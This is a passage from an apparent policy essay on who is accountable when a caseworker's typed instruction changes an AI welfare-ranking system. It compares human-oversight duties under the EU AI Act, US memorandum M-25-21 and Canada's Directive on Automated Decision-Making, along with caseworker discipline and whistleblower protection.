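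The Los Angeles experiment supports Green's first claim, but Allegheny County's screeners, who could check the underlying records, did better. Article 14 also requires more than having a human in the loop. The provider must design the system so that overseers can understand it and stay aware of automation bias. Green could fairly answer that being aware of a bias does not remove it.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person can also treat those affected with dignity and answer for the decision, and a law should specify which of these roles the person is meant to fill. A caseworker who is bad at spotting errors may still be able to listen to the 34-year-old woman and reopen her case.

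Green's alternative can fail too. High-level review offers no protection if officials withhold the facts, as happened when Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt. But Green's criticism applies especially to typed instructions, because a caseworker is a poor choice to oversee a ranking that follows their own instruction. The office should assign oversight to someone else, although the Act doesn't expressly require this.

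### Rules in the United States and Canada

American and Canadian federal rules place the duties on the government body that uses the system, so no one has to work out who has become the provider.

In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, including access to government services. Federal agencies had a year to either introduce testing, impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal, or stop using the system. Their monitoring must be able to detect changes to a system after deployment, and a new standing instruction should count as such a change. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

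Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is more specific about who is responsible. An assistant deputy minister, the senior official in charge of the programme, normally has to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, publish the results, and review it when the system's functions or scope change. At the two highest of four impact levels, a human must make the final decision. If "put older claimants first" became a standing rule, a forum would know which official should have reviewed the assessment. Published assessments have limits, since they did not enable the visa applicants to understand their own cases.

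Neither rule covers the state, provincial and local offices that handle much of North America's welfare. Both are instructions from a government to its own departments, whereas the AI Act gives outside authorities the power to investigate. The Canadian approach is still the clearest about who must act when a goal changes, and an EU office could copy it by naming a senior official for each system.

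### What the law leaves to employers and professions

The AI Act creates no special duties for an individual caseworker. Its fines fall on organisations, and each member state decides to what extent public authorities can be fined. The worker's own responsibility depends on employment contracts, civil service codes and, in regulated professions, which in some countries include social work, the rules of a professional body. Civil liability usually stays with the employer. In Germany, for example, the state pays damages for an official's breach of duty and can recover the money from the official only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

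An employer can discipline a caseworker who typed an instruction in order to help a relative, or who ignored a clear ban. The case for discipline is much weaker if the office let staff type any instruction and gave them no guidance. Article 26 will require the office to train and support the people who oversee the system, and a disciplinary panel could reasonably ask whether the office did so before blaming the caseworker.

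The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, so an employer may not retaliate against a caseworker who properly reports that the office is ignoring its duties. Because this protection covers only reports of legal breaches, a caseworker who thinks the new priority is lawful but wrong has to rely on the office's own escalation rule.
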